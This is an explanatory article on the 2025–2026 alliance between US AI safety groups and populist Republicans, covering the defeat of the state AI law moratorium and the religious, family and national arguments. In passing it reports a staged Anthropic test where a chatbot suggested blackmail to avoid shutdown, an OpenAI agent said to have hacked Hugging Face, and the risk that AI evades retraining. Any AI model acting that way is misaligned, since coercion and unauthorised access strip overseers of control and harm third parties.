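# Alliances between AI safety advocates and populist conservatives in the United States, 2025–2026

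## AI safety advocates, the populist right and the tech right

In 2025 and 2026, American organisations that fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began working with the populist wing of the Republican Party. Their partners included Steve Bannon, who was chief White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term and now hosts the *War Room* podcast, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Both groups fought a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, signed joint statements and supported some of the same bills. "The alliance" refers only to this cooperation, as the groups have no formal membership or common programme. The pairing is odd because much of the advocates' money came from Silicon Valley fortunes, and the populists regard Silicon Valley's wealth and influence as a large part of the problem.

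### What AI safety advocates fear

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm, or loss of human control, from advanced AI. Much of their worry is about superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several companies openly aim to.

AI safety advocates argue that developers cannot fully check what aims a modern AI system has learned, because they train it on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line. If the aims are slightly wrong, a system that plans well enough to pursue them will also tend to avoid shutdown or retraining, because either would keep it from achieving them. Operators can notice and fix the fault in a weak system, but they may not manage to in one that plans, persuades and writes software better than they do. The result would be loss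 of control, in which the AI acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its own future.

Advocates point to early warning signs in laboratory tests. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The scenario was staged, so the test doesn't show how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use. The newspaper also reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. In May 2023, hundreds of AI professors, along with leaders of major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement from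 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These positions are compatible, since someone could sign the statement and still think the danger is decades away.

The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. By June 2024, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claimed to support AI safety but meant something different by it. Two years later, in *The AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage described what each camp understands by the word. Safety advocates mean extinction risk, critics who work on AI ethics mean bias and discrimination, and Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") base means child safety. The tech right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to shut out competitors.

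### Donors, laboratories and officials before 2025

For most of the previous decade the advocates concentrated on elites. Much of their money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers considered rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the next century. Its most influential funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy was sceptical at first, and in 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group.

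Rich technology donors went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through grants and nonprofits, to persuade leading institutions that existential risk deserved their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer credits that spending with creating a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Even the best-known public appeal of the period, a March 2023 open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had a narrow target. The letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, called first for AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

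Accounts differ on how much influence all this had in Washington. In April 2025 an UnHerd writer said that lobbying by effective altruists had influenced the Biden administration. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group of former AI researchers and policy professionals, recalls that in 2023 very few researchers were taking safety concerns to policymakers or proposing laws. Both could be true, since a few well-placed people can shape an executive order without Congress taking much notice.

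Congress does seem to have taken little notice. *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund by the institute's staff, says that at the start of 2025 very few people in or around Congress were discussing superintelligence, loss of control or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work). The staff count more than 30 members who have since engaged with these topics in public without disparaging them, and claim substantial credit for the shift. A low starting point makes the institute's influence look larger, but it fits the Center for AI Policy's recollection.

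The elite strategy gave AI safety advocates access to officials, which depends on who is in office, but it never produced a constituency. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

### The split in the Republican coalition

The populist right is the wing of the Republican coalition that distrusts large corporations and elites. On AI its best-known figures are Bannon, Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who was a congresswoman from Georgia when the fight began. Their demands differ. Bannon talks about young people shut out of entry-level professional jobs, American chip sales to China, and "technofeudalism", his word for the rule of wealthy technology interests over ordinary Americans. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon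 sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that he has also joined the left in seeking limits on those centers. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other people with ties to Trump urged the White House to require government review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

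Hawley's bills have several aims. One would ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, reports that Greene opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because she saw it as a violation of states' rights, and that she told reporters she had not known it was in the budget bill when she voted for it.

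The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and little regulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. David Sacks, also an investor, was the White House czar for AI and cryptocurrency until early 2026. Elon Musk is usually included in the group, though he fits it badly because he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The group's central demand is preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the group's reasoning that AI will bring cures and growth, that the United States is racing China to build it, and that any constraint could make the United States lose. The tech right got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump ordered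 the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

The number of Republicans on each side is hard to estimate. The American Conservative describes the technology enthusiasts as the smallest camp and places the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a third. Members of this third camp are generally pro-business and not very interested in AI, and they side with the enthusiasts more often than not. Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that populists, pro-family conservatives and China hawks together make up more than 80% of Trump's base. His figure appears to be a guess, and he has a stake in the dispute.

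Sources also differ on who belongs to which camp. Woolf counts Senator Ted Cruz of Texas among the tech right's allies, while The American Conservative places him in the middle. Gage (2026) lists Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the tech right in *The AI factions*, an edition of the guide updated after the November elections, although an adviser to the group likens unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

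### What changed in January 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to find and undo policies made under Biden's order if they stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Sacks took charge of AI policy at the White House, with Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior adviser. The officials with whom safety advocates had spent years building relationships had left or now worked for people who disagreed with the advocates.

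AI safety advocates needed Republican votes to get federal rules through Congress. Republicans held both chambers, with 53 of the 100 seats in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, so Democrats needed four Republican senators even to block a provision in one. Advocates who only wanted to keep the states' rules therefore needed Republican votes too, as the Senate's vote of July 2025 showed.

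AI safety advocates were unlikely to find allies in the tech right. Sacks has complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that turns consumers against AI. Populists also had a grievance against the tech right. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on Sacks, whom he called a representative of Big Tech. The advocates lost their allies in the executive branch at about the time that populists were losing arguments inside an administration they had helped elect. Growing public irritation with AI companies would probably have drawn the two groups together to some degree under any president.

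### The main organisations

Five AI safety groups recur in the history of the alliance. The Future of Life Institute has the broadest aims. According to its *About us* page, its mission is to steer transformative technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, away from extreme, large-scale risks. Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is founder and chair. The board also includes Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and one of the largest donors to AI safety. The institute wants to prohibit building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

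Americans for Responsible Innovation has a broader, more conventional agenda that covers current harms, national security and emerging risks. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded it in late 2023 with the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. The group supports binding safeguards and company liability, and it opposes preemption. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) asked senators whether they would repeat the mistakes of Section 230 with AI. That 1996 law protects internet platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post.

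The Alliance for Secure AI often works with Carson's group. Its chief executive is Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist. It launched in 2025 with an advertising campaign tailored to different political audiences. It opposes a ban on state AI laws and supports controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* lists two joint efforts from 2026: a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers asked Congress to reject preemption, and a request that Trump investigate OpenAI after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

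The AI Policy Network is the lobbying group most willing to talk to politicians explicitly about loss of control over AI. Daniel Colson is its executive director, and its president is Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon. Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* lists security rules for data centres and transparency requirements for developers among the group's aims. It also mentions more than two dozen private events, typically dinners, with key members of Congress over a year, and says about half of the group's contacts were with each party. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip Beall took to China to make the American case about loss of control before Trump met President Xi Jinping.

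Public First Action is the electoral arm of the AI safety movement. Carson founded it in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes its cause as AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. It has separate political action committees for Republican and Democratic candidates, and Anthropic is its largest disclosed donor. Stewart also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists Dean Ball as a visiting fellow on that team. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, and The American Conservative considers him probably the most eloquent spokesman for the technology enthusiasts.

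### Stability and substance

The alliance's importance depends partly on whether it survives when cooperation hurts one of the partners. For a populist, the harm is usually a breach with Trump. Humans First, the conservative group that organised the May 2026 letter, has already faced this problem. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure, and its spokesman insists that its members have been loyal to the president from the beginning. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source who said that nobody in the group has any access or influence in the White House. Conservative outlets have also disowned the group.

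Safety advocates face different problems. They may have to spend their effort on a partner's bill that does nothing about loss of control over AI, or quarrel with an AI company whose money supports their candidates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, sees a risk that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies". Starr worries that polarisation could stall a strategy that depends on both parties.

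It is also unclear whether the partners want the same rules or only share an opponent. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute has said that on this issue alone Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer cautions that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Their shared opposition to preemption is little evidence that they want the same rules, because people can defend state AI laws to protect children, to preserve federalism or to guard against dangerous models.

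Specific rules are a better test of how far the groups' aims overlap. Safety advocates want compulsory checks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the checks could catch a dangerous capability before release. The Humans First signatories also asked for such checks, though their complaint was about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. An age limit for chatbots would please Hawley but would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A writer at Blaze Media, the conservative company that Beck founded, has talked with Bannon and others about the "AI war" and divides it into a spiritual theatre and a material one, with water, electricity and jobs as the material issues. If Congress dealt with all three, the danger that safety advocates describe would remain, but populists would lose some of their reasons for working with them.

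## The July 2025 Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws

The first big test of the partners' shared opposition to preemption was the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years. House Republicans put it into President Trump's budget bill in May, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The contest was much closer than that vote suggests. A handful of Republican senators decided it, and most of them gave reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

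### How the moratorium got into the budget bill

In May 2024, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium", under which states would hold off regulating AI while Congress worked out national rules. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override at least some state rules. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework to replace them. The moratorium included no such framework, and Obsolete says Congress had never really overridden state rules without replacing them.

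The House text was part of Section 43201 of a 1,038-page bill. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), it would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (software that scores or classifies people or cases to guide a decision). It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology, and laws with criminal penalties.

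Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* that Republicans had put the moratorium in a section of the bill on modernising federal computer systems. Few House members had reason to look for it there. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium had drawn more attention outside the House, where state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties objected before the vote and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee criticised it at a hearing the day before.

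Greene had missed the clause. She told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 3 June she announced that she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. One switched vote would have reversed the May result. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended the clause as vital for national security (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, told Obsolete that Greene would face "unbelievable pressure" if she alone stood in the way of the president's main bill. The Senate removed the moratorium before her pledge was tested.

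### The arithmetic of blocking and passing

Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify, and keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes. If the parliamentarian had ruled against the moratorium, the 47 Democrats could have removed it by themselves, since the other 53 senators could not have reached 60.

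Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause in early June to avoid this. Roll Call (2025) reported that his version dropped the outright ban and offered $500 million through the federal broadband programme to states that paused their AI rules. Many insiders still expected the parliamentarian to reject it, but she accepted it on 21 June. Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete that the clause's progress had caught him and others off guard.

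After that ruling, opponents had to find a majority to strike the clause. With all 47 Democrats on their side, three Republicans would have produced a 50–50 tie, which defeats an amendment unless the vice president votes for it. Four Republicans would have settled the matter. The same 47 Democrats need many more Republicans to pass a law:

| Task in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of the 53 Republicans |
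|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a provision from a budget bill | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| End a filibuster on an ordinary bill | 60 | 13 | 25% |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 | 20 | 38% |

Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

Blocking a provision is also easier than passing a law for reasons besides the number of votes required. Senators may offer unlimited amendments to a budget bill in a marathon session known as a vote-a-rama, so opponents of the moratorium could force a vote that their leaders did not want. Sponsors of an ordinary bill depend on those leaders to schedule it. They then need the House to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Four Republicans can also vote to delete a clause for unrelated reasons, while the 13 who help pass a law have to accept the same wording.

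Republican dissenters matter less when preemption comes up in an ordinary bill. Supporters need 60 votes for such a bill, so even a united Republican Party would have to win over seven Democrats. Each Republican who objects raises that number by one.

### Why Republicans objected

Hawley opposed the clause almost as soon as the House had passed it. In NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*, he framed the issue as one of individual rights, such as a person's right to protect private information or an artist's right to protect songs. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reported that by 12 June he was drafting an amendment with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to remove the clause. On 24 June he promised Bannon's audience that he would get it removed. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Blackburn, Rand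 Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the other leading Republican opponents in the Senate.

Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. In the excerpt published in the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, they support the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and object only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Each governor had state laws to defend. Sanders had signed three on AI that year, covering intellectual property, the use of people's likenesses, and child sexual abuse material.

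Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and to the state's other US senator, John Cornyn, on 30 June. She argued that the moratorium would undo Texas's new rules on child pornography, data privacy and discrimination, and would trample on states' rights. The Dallas Express (2025) points out that her husband, Ken Paxton, was challenging Cornyn in a primary, though her letter did not mention the race. The letter probably changed few votes, because Cruz had written the Senate version, Cornyn had already expressed concern, and it arrived the day before the vote.

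Blackburn was mainly concerned about Nashville. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices and likenesses, and she did not want Congress to suspend it before passing a federal equivalent. Vice President JD Vance said that he did not want California's rules to control AI, but that he agreed country artists needed protection and could "go both ways" on the moratorium. Axios (2025) also quoted Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, telling Bannon's listeners that the clause would let technology companies censor conservatives. Florida and Texas had laws meant to prevent such censorship.

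Cruz's decision to tie the ban to broadband money created another grievance. Obsolete reported that Montana and New York were due to receive similar sums from the programme, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Republican states, which tend to be more rural, would have found the money harder to refuse and would have given up their power to regulate AI to get it.

Loss of control over AI hardly came up in the debate. Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but she returned to federalism in the same sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and worries mostly about extinction, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that almost nobody except the podcaster Joe Rogan had publicly voiced existential worries. He presumed that these worries had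 a large influence in the background, but he gave no evidence.

### The collapse of the compromise

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn reached a deal with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and would spare state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. In return she dropped her planned amendment to strip the clause. To be exempt, however, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written specifically to restrain AI, like the ELVIS Act, would have had trouble meeting that test.

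Advocacy groups immediately attacked this condition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a page of reactions collected for the committee's Democrats, includes a warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation that the moratorium would still cover the ELVIS Act. A Coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June.

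Conservative activists started their own campaign that morning. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, reconstructs the day from interviews. At eight o'clock Davis phoned Bannon, told him the compromise was worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had assumed the matter was settled because Blackburn had accepted the deal. He gave Davis the time, and by Davis's count 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to say his audience would back her if she withdrew.

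At about six in the evening, Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had. She confirmed it two hours later in a statement saying the clause could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By nine she had filed an amendment to strike it, co-sponsored by the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on. Nguyen counts Collins as the fourth Republican opponent, after Blackburn, Hawley and Paul. Johnson would have been the fifth if he had voted as he spoke.

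Trump had reportedly approved the five-year deal, and its supporters hoped he would endorse it publicly and win over loyal senators. Davis told AP that he had texted the president and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Trump said nothing overnight. At about four in the morning the Senate approved Blackburn's amendment, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

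Nguyen reads the 52 Republican votes for the amendment as proof of the populists' strength. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute, which had backed the moratorium, disagrees. He says Republican leaders staged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill, after Blackburn's reversal had thrown it into disarray. He calls the result "a really close win", and Mowshowitz quotes and accepts his account. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look small, but the winning side gave a similar account. Brown and O'Brien reported that the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the moratorium, said it had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many Republicans opposed the moratorium on its merits. Probably four or five had committed themselves to opposing it before the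 outcome was clear.

### How much of the result belongs to the alliance

AI safety groups did a lot of conventional lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation pressed members of Congress and hosted a letter from 260 state lawmakers on its website, according to a footnote in Law360. It also led the 30 June letter with Common Sense Media, the youth group Young People's Alliance and Encode, another AI policy group. The Alliance for Secure AI prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that Cruz had himself voiced alarm about AI "going rogue". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the moratorium to free trade agreements, which populists often criticize for harming American workers.

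AI safety groups were a small part of the opposition to the ban. The Future of Life Institute is listed in the 30 June letter with more than 130 others, including Greenpeace, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter's arguments concern children, artists and the powers of the states, and it does not mention catastrophic risk. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits outside groups with two contributions. They warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, and they publicised the loophole in Blackburn's deal. Safety groups helped publicise the loophole, but children's and consumer groups did too, and would presumably have done so without them.

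Conservatives had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium and needed no prompting from safety advocates. This was true of Hawley, Greene, the governors, the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank. Thierer, who had proposed the idea, told AP after the vote that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". Van Beek, a lobbyist for a safety group, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Davis and Bannon described them. His account carries weight because he gave them the credit when he had reason to claim some of it himself.

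Bannon's role remains uncertain. A spokesperson for Blackburn denied that he had persuaded her to abandon the deal. She had opposed the moratorium since May, and by the afternoon of 30 June she had access to detailed objections that her compromise failed to protect musicians as intended. The main effect of Bannon's call may have been to promise her political protection for a step she already had reason to take. The evidence that Davis influenced Trump comes from Davis himself, although Trump's silence is consistent with his account.

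Neither Nguyen's account nor AP's describes a joint plan between safety groups and Bannon's circle. In June 2025 the two camps ran parallel campaigns against the same clause, and they overlapped only in a few joint letters with social conservatives and some advertising aimed at the right. Populist pressure was probably decisive in the last 24 hours, but only because Democrats were ready to supply 47 votes. The Senate would probably have voted the same way without the safety groups' campaign.

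### Later attempts at preemption

In November 2025 Trump endorsed preemption himself, and Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. In December he signed the executive order against state AI laws, under which states could also lose broadband funding. A 2026 Senate draft revived preemption and paired it with safety rules.

Several of the same Republicans resisted even when the president himself was trying to block state AI laws. Sanders told him and his allies to drop their plan to do so through the defence bill, Fortune (2025) reported, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the plan an insult to voters. Paxton led 16 Texas state senators, nine of them Republicans, in a letter opposing any new federal restriction on state AI laws. After Trump issued his executive order against those laws, she said Texas could not be "handcuffed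 by the federal government", according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*. Hawley was still opposing efforts to block state rules in January 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026).

Their opposition had less effect against an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. In July 2025, Republican senators could vote for Blackburn's amendment without openly breaking with Trump, who had stayed silent. Opponents can challenge an order in court, but to cancel it by law over Trump's veto they would need 20 Republican senators, compared with the four who were enough in July 2025.

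## The arguments that persuade populist conservatives

During the fight over the moratorium, almost nobody publicly cited the risk of losing control of AI. Over the following year, advocates raised that risk with conservative audiences, usually in terms of religion, family, work and national loyalty. These arguments can all lead a listener to oppose superintelligence, but their premises differ from the safety argument's, and the differences affect which systems a law should forbid and for how long.

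### Conferences, podcasts and churches

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, calls himself a political conservative and an effective altruist. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at the annual National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. In his talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", he said it would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Miller wrote that most safety advocates lean left and seemed to be ignoring possible allies in the party that controlled the federal government.

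Bannon's *War Room* became another outlet for these arguments. Joe Allen, who worked on the show, interviewed Miller and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues about the loss of control over AI without adding religious or patriotic appeals. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), he described current systems as "grown not crafted", argued that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, and called for an international ban on research towards it.

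Allen's case against AI is largely religious. He has a degree in religion and science from Boston University. Bannon wrote the foreword to his book *Dark Aeon*. In March 2026 Allen spoke at First Baptist Church in Dallas, one of the country's largest megachurches, according to a profile carried by the television station KRDO. He also organised for Humans First, which held at least nine town halls in one month of 2026. Spitfire News reported that he promoted the tour on *War Room*.

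Humans First originally sought a broader audience. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, where Allen represented the MAGA side. Jeremy Ornstein, who was known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, was one of the organisers. A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, apparently because its founders thought a conservative group could reach the right more easily.

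### Humans made in God's image

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says the crux of conservative scepticism is a belief about "man's place in the cosmos". He told Woolf that evangelicals believe that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. Allen told Woolf that AI developers want to copy the human mind and then build something greater, "a de facto God", which he considers among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt. Miller, an agnostic, told NatCon that developers were summoning a "sand-god" (chips are made from sand) that would offer no love, mercy or salvation.

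Bannon told Jon Stokes, an AI entrepreneur who writes Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, that the Holy Spirit makes people in the likeness of God, "and now this is man doing it". He added that "you can't unwind this", a concern that doesn't depend on religious belief. Soares similarly warns that there will be no second attempt.

Believers who start from the same doctrine want very different rules for AI. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. They wanted it "accelerating responsibly". One signatory, the pastor Jeff Grenell, tells the ministers he trains that AI may write them an outline but not a manuscript. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate, used her NatCon speech to attack transhumanism, the belief that technology should take human abilities beyond their present limits. She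 called it an existential threat to human dignity, but she praised AI as a tool for medicine, transport and data analysis and wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. She objects to AI when it replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft.

The doctrine can therefore support anything from a seminary's rule on sermons to a permanent ban on superintelligence. It does not persuade all believers. Stokes, a Christian, compares the talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire, because he does not expect anyone to build superintelligence. He still thinks the demon imagery could rally far more people than the technology lobby expected.

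### Companies that nobody elected

Bannon asked Stokes whether "the tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". Allen made the same complaint at a debate in Dallas in September 2026, saying that billionaires made decisions that people like him were subject to and that "we were not consulted". According to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he dominated the event, and he told the audience that the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint", which speakers on the American right seldom recommend. Earlier in the day Curtis Yarvin, an influential writer on the new right, had dismissed the safety warnings, saying that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply".

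In their May 2026 letter to Trump, the Humans First signatories demanded compulsory review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews, the Washington Examiner reported. Steinhauser, from an AI safety group, signed the letter alongside the populists Bannon and Kremer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

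This is probably the closest match between any populist argument and the safety argument. The two lead to different conclusions about remedies that change who holds the power. If an elected government took over the companies' most advanced systems, voters would have a say, which would answer much of Allen's complaint but not the safety advocates', since a machine that ignores its operators will ignore elected ones too. Stokes wants to spread the power instead, so that anyone can run and modify the core technology on a laptop. That would weaken the large companies but make loss of control harder to correct, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

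Bannon also doubts the competence of the people building AI. In a November 2025 broadcast transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), he said he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything" outside a very narrow area of technology. Safety advocates would not make that exception, because they fear that even excellent engineers do not know how to control a superintelligence.

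### Families and work

For most of his NatCon talk, Miller assumed that humanity would survive and that the AI industry's best case would come true. Even then, he argued, machines could learn any new job faster than people could retrain for it, so unemployment would be permanent. He said the companies would fund a vast welfare state for as long as they chose, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and every child would become an economic ward of the state. Young people who grew used to artificial partners would find no human worth marrying. Hawley also spoke about unemployment at the conference. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions, which have long experience of confronting new machines.

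Much of the harm in this argument comes from AI that already exists, so a ban on superintelligence would not stop it. Stokes says his start-up has stopped hiring junior programmers because existing AI tools do their work, and companies already sell companion chatbots. The argument also allows for some uses of AI in family life. Miller is chief science adviser to Keeper, a company that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children.

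A law meant to protect families might also reduce the risk of catastrophe if it uses measures that address AI harms more generally. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Legislators could respond by requiring testing before release and independent audits, making companies liable and protecting whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a dangerous frontier model. But the family argument gives legislators no reason to go beyond age restrictions or parental controls, and the researchers, who include staff of the Seismic Foundation, concede that legislators could just as easily stop there.

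### Nation and tradition

Miller compared superintelligent systems to immigrants. He said they "won't be American in any meaningful sense", would not assimilate, marry or worship, and would multiply in American data centres and take American jobs. According to *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), an account reproduced by the Institute for Family Studies, he also took the microphone after Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, told a panel that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told Sankar that the AI industry was globalist, secular and transhumanist, and had virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism. Bannon, who closed the conference, also doubted that Silicon Valley's engineers were dedicated to the United States.

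Stokes describes a struggle over the late stages of training, when companies choose the examples and human ratings that give a chatbot its manner and moral outlook. Conservatives who dislike "woke" chatbots could respond by demanding that patriots make these choices, which would resolve their complaint. Those who fear Beijing could want a conservative American superintelligence as soon as possible.

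Miller said the United States and China are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain, because a superintelligence would become a third player and beat them both. He suggested that Xi Jinping might be persuaded that the Communist Party would lose its power to such a machine. Once both governments understood this, he argued, neither would be tempted to cheat on a global ban.

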